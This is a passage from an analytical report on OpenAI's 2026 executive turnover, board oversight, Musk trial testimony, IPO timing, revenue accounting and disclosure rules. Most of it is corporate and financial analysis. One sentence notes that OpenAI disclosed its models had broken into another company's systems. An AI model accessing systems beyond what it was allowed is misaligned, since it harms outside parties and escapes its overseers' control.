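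The timetable had moved toward the one Friar reportedly wanted, but this doesn't show she won an argument. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, which kept an earlier IPO possible. It also had other reasons to wait. Dina mentions hopes for a higher price, and Friar told staff that the March funding round gave the company flexibility.

Most likely, Friar and Altman disagreed about timing, and Altman held at least one important conversation without her. There is no comparable evidence that he kept excluding her after April.

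### Brockman's earlier record

The suspicion that Brockman gained power at his colleagues' expense draws partly on events before 2026. Сизов's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article summarizes Karen Hao's account, in her book *Empire of AI*, of the years after 2019, when Brockman lost most of his management duties. In her account, Brockman undeniably contributed to projects such as GPT-4 but was also disruptive, and he encouraged internal competition that helped bring about Altman's firing in 2023.

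The 2023 crisis had other causes too, above all the directors' distrust of Altman. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites the journalist Kara Swisher's account of divided loyalties, with Altman and Brockman on one side and Sutskever and the director Helen Toner on the other.

In August 2024 Brockman announced a sabbatical through the end of the year, calling it his "first time to relax" since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier. Stratechery asked him in September 2026 whether the leave was related to the events of 2023. He did not answer that part of the question. He said the crisis had revealed "interpersonal tensions that had built up" and that the company had not dealt with them early enough, but he did not say whether he had caused any of them.

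Brockman said OpenAI had "a lot of management debt" a couple of years earlier, meaning problems that build up when a company puts off difficult decisions about people and structure. He thought it had since done the work to fix them. When the interviewer suggested that OpenAI might be veering from one reorganization to the next, he answered that the right team for one phase is sometimes wrong for another. He said he had spent much of 2026 building a new leadership team.

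This description of his plans is credible and fits his decision to replace Dresser, but the winner of an internal contest would probably say the same thing. Hao's account doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes a period when Brockman had great influence but managed few people. A founder in that position can confuse other managers' teams by stepping into their projects. By the summer of 2026, Brockman was formally responsible for product, sales and infrastructure, so staff in those areas at least knew who was in charge.

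Brockman's relationship with Altman had also changed. Field told The Verge that in OpenAI's early years, Brockman and Sutskever sometimes questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. She thought Brockman's loyalty in 2023 won Altman's trust. If she was right, Brockman didn't have to compete very hard for Altman's attention in 2026.

### The limits of unnamed sources

In August, Axios and the Financial Times published opposite accounts of the departures one day apart. Besides the source who blamed underperforming leaders, Axios quoted one who called Brockman "a founder in founder mode", an admiring term for a founder who gets involved at every level of a company. The Financial Times then reported that executives were competing for Altman's attention. All of the sources were unnamed, and each account would serve someone's interests.

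An executive who has lost a job has a reason to blame politics, since the other explanation may be that their work was not good enough. People who remain have a reason to blame performance, especially if they helped decide who should go. Former employees may also own shares, and so have a financial reason not to damage the company before an IPO. The Financial Times described its sources on Simo as "close to OpenAI", which could mean employees, former employees, investors or advisers, so readers can't tell which of these motives applies.

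Executives' public statements usually understate conflict. When Altman returned in November 2023, he told employees in a message OpenAI published that he held "zero ill will" toward Sutskever, who had helped remove him. Sutskever left the company six months later. Simo's thanks to Brockman in July 2026 are therefore only weak evidence that they worked well together.

Nusca, PYMNTS, Zitron, Business Chief, Friedman and 智东西 all relied on the same article in The Information for the claim that Friar was excluded. Their reports help show what the article contained, but they don't independently confirm it.

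The evidence about 2023 is much stronger than the evidence about 2026. It includes memos that Sutskever wrote for the board, a vote, and later public accounts by participants such as Toner. There is no similar evidence of rivalry in 2026. Robinson and the three dismissed safety researchers criticized OpenAI under their own names, but their criticism concerned safety and disclosure, not which executive should have more power.

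### Rivalry or a planned simplification

If rivalry drove the changes, we would expect executives to have lost duties without a clear business reason, the winners to have replaced their rivals' allies, and people who disagreed with the winners to have lost influence. If the changes were a planned simplification, we would expect fewer management layers and senior posts, with successors ready and few reversals. Both explanations predict that Brockman would gain power, so his rise doesn't help to choose between them.

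The table compares the explanations with events that do help.

| What happened | Rivalry | Planned simplification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chose the superapp and gave Brockman the overhaul before Simo's leave | Neutral | Supports |
| Dresser moved under Simo in April and under Brockman in July | Neutral | Counts against |
| Alexander, whom Simo had recruited, got a larger job in May | Counts against | Neutral |
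| Brockman reportedly dismissed Dresser, whom Simo had also recruited | Supports | Possible, since a successor was ready |
| Friar kept her job and gained duties after a reported disagreement with Altman | Counts against | Neutral |
| OpenAI replaced its revenue chief and added a new senior sales post | Neutral | Counts against |

Some of these observations are weaker than they look. OpenAI said Simo had worked on the May reorganization, so she may have chosen Alexander herself. Friar may have kept her job because replacing a finance chief while preparing an IPO would alarm investors. Even so, neither case looks like an attempt to remove people who were loyal to Simo or who disagreed with Altman.

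The strongest evidence that the reorganization was planned is the merger of the product teams around a single app. That plan doesn't explain why Brockman also took over sales in July, or why finance and strategy stayed outside his control. If OpenAI had intended from the start to put one person in charge of the business, it would probably have given him those two as well.

Simo's illness and Altman's habit of delegating explain more of this than rivalry does. When Simo became too ill to continue, Altman needed someone to take over and Brockman was already running product, so the change didn't require a plot or a detailed plan. Sizov's version of the TechCrunch article compares the reorganization to a familiar cycle in which founders bring in experienced executives to prepare a company for an IPO. At OpenAI, a founder then took back much of the work.

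Rivalry may still have affected individual decisions. For instance, Brockman could have pressed for control of sales in July, and nobody has reported how that decision was made. Dresser's reported dismissal is the best public example of one executive forcing out another, but Brockman was already her boss, and a wish to choose his own sales chief explains it better than a power struggle.

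## Who controls OpenAI's leadership, and what going public would change

Executives rather than directors appear to have decided the changes of 2026. There is no public sign that the board of OpenAI Group or the OpenAI Foundation approved, questioned or reviewed any of them. Simo, Altman, Brockman and Chen each told staff about the changes in their own areas. Press accounts also attribute the changes to management. For example, 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) describes Altman as reorganizing the company to reduce costs and favor profitable work, while Brockman gained influence.

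### The board's part in the changes

The directors may have been involved even though no decision of theirs is public, as OpenAI doesn't publish its board minutes. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws or board determine how officers are chosen, and boards commonly pick the chief executive and let that person make most appointments below. The directors at least knew about Simo's leave, since she thanked them for their support in July, and they would normally expect to hear in advance that the president was taking over products and sales.

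In the safety reorganization, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had an obvious interest in who would assess catastrophic risks after July, but it has made no known public statement on that question. The agreement with California also requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, cites outside groups that doubt the Foundation has done so.

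The same critics doubt that the directors are independent enough to challenge management, because most of them sit on both boards and some have business interests at stake. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned Cerebras shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

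These interests don't show that any director made a bad decision, and directors can stay out of votes that affect them. But the board is supposed to supervise the executives who choose OpenAI's suppliers, and a director with money in a supplier has a reason to avoid a quarrel with those executives. The critics report that a US House committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to examine Altman's dealings.

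### Testimony in the Musk trial

The best public evidence on how OpenAI's board works comes from a lawsuit about earlier events. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose of the organization they had founded together. He wanted the court to remove Altman and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks.

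Several former directors testified that management had not told them enough. Helen Toner said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Tasha McCauley had thought the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but this depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice's summary of her testimony (2026).

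Murati described a similar problem inside management. She said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

Murati also testified that Altman set executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that his 2023 memo to the board had made the same complaint and had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Both senior colleagues were describing Altman's conduct in 2023, so their testimony makes the anonymous 2026 report of executives competing for his attention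 somewhat more believable, but it isn't evidence about 2026 itself.

Altman disputed this account, saying there had been "misunderstandings" with the board and that he "was not trying to deceive" it, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of the witnesses against him had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned, Murati runs a competing company, and Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. But Murati also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify firing him, which makes her testimony more persuasive.

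OpenAI's investors had no formal part in Altman's firing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had known nothing about it beforehand, according to Courthouse News. His influence on what followed is disputed. One of Musk's lawyers said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing a new board for the nonprofit. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

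On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Because the jury found the suit late, it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, as Michigan Public (2026) pointed out. It also did not rule on whether the former directors' accounts were accurate.

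Brockman, OpenAI's president and a defendant, announced his new product organization three days before the verdict. OpenAI expanded his role while a court was still considering a request to remove its chief executive.

The board described in the testimony has almost entirely changed, and D'Angelo is the only director from November 2023 who has served continuously since. But Altman still runs the company, and part-time directors still depend on management for most of what they know. The 2023 crisis also showed that the legal power to fire the chief executive is of limited use if the staff refuse to accept the decision.

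The 2026 changes may have made that power harder to use. In 2023 the board could make Murati interim chief executive. At the start of 2026, Simo, who had run a public company, was a plausible successor. By August Simo, Lightcap and Dresser had all left or were leaving, and the obvious internal replacement for Altman was Brockman, who resigned in protest the last time a board dismissed Altman. Directors could still hire someone from outside, but they would have little help from an experienced deputy independent of both founders.

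### The IPO timetable

OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO by June 9, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The filing was confidential, so the SEC reviews the draft and sends comments before the public can read it. A company must publish the document at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it presents the shares to investors. Until OpenAI does so, outsiders can't check how it has described its management to the SEC.

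Expectations about the date then moved back by stages.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the timing | Expected date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | Press report | Possibly 2027 | Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation |
| August 19 | Friar, to staff | 2027 or sooner | Timing depended on growth |
| September 11 | Altman, in an interview | Not 2026 | AI safety |
| December 4 | Press report | Sometime in 2027 | None given |

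The June report is Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reports that Friar gave staff her forecast at an all-hands meeting in August.

In September, Altman gave a different explanation, telling Fortune's editor-in-chief that what was happening with AI safety would make it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI still had work to do on safety and alignment and on cooperation between governments and the industry.

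Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives found them easier to talk about than present problems. The timing gives some support to this doubt. Reports of an IPO delay to 2027 appeared in June, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and cited price as the reason. Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, but it probably wasn't the original reason. Anthropic, meanwhile, went ahead with its own IPO two months after Coxon's resignation.

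The management turnover may have been a reason to wait, though neither Altman nor Friar cited it. Rajic had been in charge of sales for less than three weeks when Altman ruled out going public in 2026, and a new sales chief is easier to present to investors after a few quarters of results.

### Revenue and the comparison with Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue jumped over the summer and then stopped growing.

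| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of July | About $30 billion | Calculated from the August figure |
| Late August | More than $40 billion | Financial Times, after 35% growth since the start of July |
| End of September | $50 billion | Financial Times |
| End of November | About $50 billion | Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources |

The November figure was about 20% below OpenAI's internal plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies a target of roughly $62 billion. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "rapidly growing", that advertising was expanding quickly and that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

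Spending is also rising. Forlini cites a report by The Information that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, but OpenAI plans to spend far more on computing from 2027.

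*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes how OpenAI calculates annualized revenue. The company adds the money from active subscriptions in a recent period to a yearly projection of what customers will pay for usage. The projection can change quickly. If a bank's programmers use Codex heavily for one month to finish a project, the projection may extend that month's usage across the whole year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune.

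These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 in revenue and treat the $20 as a cost, or report only the $80 it receives. Anthropic counts such sales in full. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but that figure had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method. The unadjusted number was about $20 billion lower, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

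In August, Parekh compared more than $40 billion at OpenAI with $65 billion at Anthropic, a gap of up to $25 billion. If the adjustment raised OpenAI's August figure by 40%, as it did in September, OpenAI would have had about $56 billion and the gap would shrink to about $9 billion. This estimate is rough because the share of sales through partners may have changed between the two months, but Anthropic was probably still ahead.

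The flat revenue in autumn was the first real test of the organization Brockman built. The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, a model from Chen's research organization. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Brockman was only partly responsible for the November shortfall, just as Simo was only partly responsible for the missed targets early in the year. Still, the shortfall weakens any claim that putting products and sales under one person had solved OpenAI's commercial problems.

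### The tender offer

*Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026) links the leadership changes to the summer's tender offer of nearly $7 billion. Some tired employees reportedly saw the offer as a chance to leave.

That is plausible, because an employee who plans to buy a house or start a company with money from an IPO has a strong reason to stay until then. A tender offer removes much of that reason, especially when the IPO has just slipped to the following year. Even after an IPO, employees usually must wait about six months to sell.

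Former employees told Fortune that many sellers made $10 million. If that was typical, the $7 billion offer would have paid about 700 people, compared with a staff of roughly 4,500, though some of the sellers may already have left. How many sellers then resigned is unknown, and Lightcap is the only senior executive whose exit fits the timing well.

Anyone who sold shares only to leave the company also missed a later rise in OpenAI's reported valuation, which by November was 47% higher than in the tender offer. Employees who leave can generally keep shares they have already earned, so someone who expected the price to rise could have resigned without selling.

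### What OpenAI would have to disclose

An IPO would require OpenAI to disclose some of the information that now comes from leaked memos. Under SEC rules, the prospectus (the main document for investors) must name the company's executive officers and give their ages, positions and business experience over the past five years. Executive officers include the president, anyone in charge of a main business unit or function such as sales or finance, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. OpenAI would have to decide whether people such as Chen, Kwon and Rajic qualify, and the prospectus would show its decision.

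The prospectus must also explain the main risks of buying the shares. Companies usually list dependence on key people among these risks, and OpenAI would find it hard to leave this out after Brockman told CNBC that he and Altman were the constants. The prospectus would also have to report how many shares OpenAI's directors and top executives own, and describe significant transactions in which they have a personal interest, which would probably include deals with Cerebras or Sierra.

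None of this requires OpenAI to provide an organization chart. In a prospectus, the company could list Brockman as president and Friar as chief financial officer without explaining who settles a disagreement between them.

Once public, OpenAI would have to report certain departures within four business days in a filing called Form 8-K. The rule covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and anyone who does a similar job. It also covers directors and the "named executive officers", who are mainly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives.

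The SEC could loosen these requirements before they apply to OpenAI. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion piece by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), reports that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure in IPOs with higher valuations. Both writers belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. The coalition asked the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

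### How the rules would have applied to Simo

If OpenAI had already been publicly traded in 2026, Simo would have been an executive officer, because she ran the company's products and business. She would probably also have been one of the best-paid, and therefore a named executive officer, though her pay hasn't been disclosed.

Simo's leave began with the memo of Friday, April 3. SEC staff have said that a company must file a report when its finance chief temporarily hands over the job. If the same reasoning applied to Simo, OpenAI would have had until April 9 to file.

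It is less clear whether the May 15 change would have required a filing. Simo kept her title and Brockman was already president, so nobody left or received a post listed in the rule. SEC staff treat an executive as having left a position if the company removes so many duties that the person no longer really holds it. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that Simo still had the business side of her job and was expected back. The company might therefore not have reported the change, even though it gave Brockman lasting control of its products.

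Simo announced her resignation on Thursday, July 9, so the report would have been due by Wednesday, July 15. If she had told OpenAI earlier, the four business days would have started then. The report would have had to include the fact and date of her departure, but not the reason, a description of her illness or a list of who was taking over each duty. Investors would have learned less from it than from her post on X and the leaked messages.

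The main benefit would have been reliability, because companies face legal penalties for false statements in these reports. OpenAI would also have had to report promptly in April that Lightcap had lost the chief operating officer's job. It would not have had to say whether it had dismissed Dresser. But if she was a named executive officer and received a significant severance agreement, OpenAI would have had to describe the terms, which might have given readers a strong clue about whether it had.

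Most of the other changes would have gone undisclosed. Malone, Heidecke and Scandinaro probably ranked too low for the rule to apply, and it doesn't cover the breakup of a team. Investors would still have relied on news reports to learn who was assessing catastrophic risks.

### Who would control a public OpenAI

Shareholders can usually vote against directors if they think management is unstable. OpenAI's shareholders would have almost no such power, because the Foundation appoints the directors. Bracy explains that this control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from the Foundation's financial stake, so the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

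US stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. They exempt companies where one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, and OpenAI could probably claim that exemption. State officials would still be a separate check on the company. California's attorney general can enforce the promises OpenAI made in 2025 and, according to Bracy, has confirmed an investigation into it.

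The Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price, so it could in principle dismiss successful executives for taking too many risks. *OpenAI Report Card* argues instead that a board with so much overlap will never put the mission first. The Foundation is not known to have overruled the company's management, so investors have little basis for predicting what it would do.

Anthropic set out a different arrangement in its IPO filing of October 26. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. The founders lose this special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore have about as little power at Anthropic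 as they would at OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders have legal power that doesn't depend on their jobs, while Altman and Brockman have no known equivalent. The trust is also more clearly separate from management than the OpenAI Foundation, because nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

### How investors judged the turnover

Few investors have spoken publicly about OpenAI's executives, and the large shareholder who described a clear-out did so anonymously. Parekh saw the changes as deliberate and called them "standard pre-IPO housekeeping". But TechCentral.ie reported unrest among investors over the departures, and they have a reason to worry because OpenAI depends on two founders.

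The prices investors paid are better evidence than the comments a few of them made. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and at $1.25 trillion in the November funding reported by Bloomberg. Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Malone and Katti left or announced their departures between those dates. The turnover didn't stop investors from paying a much higher price, although the price might have risen further without it.

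Investors' enthusiasm had weakened by early December. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing both the amount and the target valuation, and thought slower revenue growth could be one reason. The largest market reactions followed news about OpenAI's finances and the timing of its IPO. SoftBank's shares fell in June on the report that the IPO might be delayed, and shares of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12% on December 4 as investors reacted to OpenAI's revenue and to trouble at Nvidia.

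Anthropic's IPO gave investors another way to buy shares in a leading AI company. It raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, and by December 4 the shares were 45% above the IPO price. That suggests plenty of demand for such shares. Investors reading OpenAI's prospectus will also compare the company directly with a competitor whose seven founders have all stayed.
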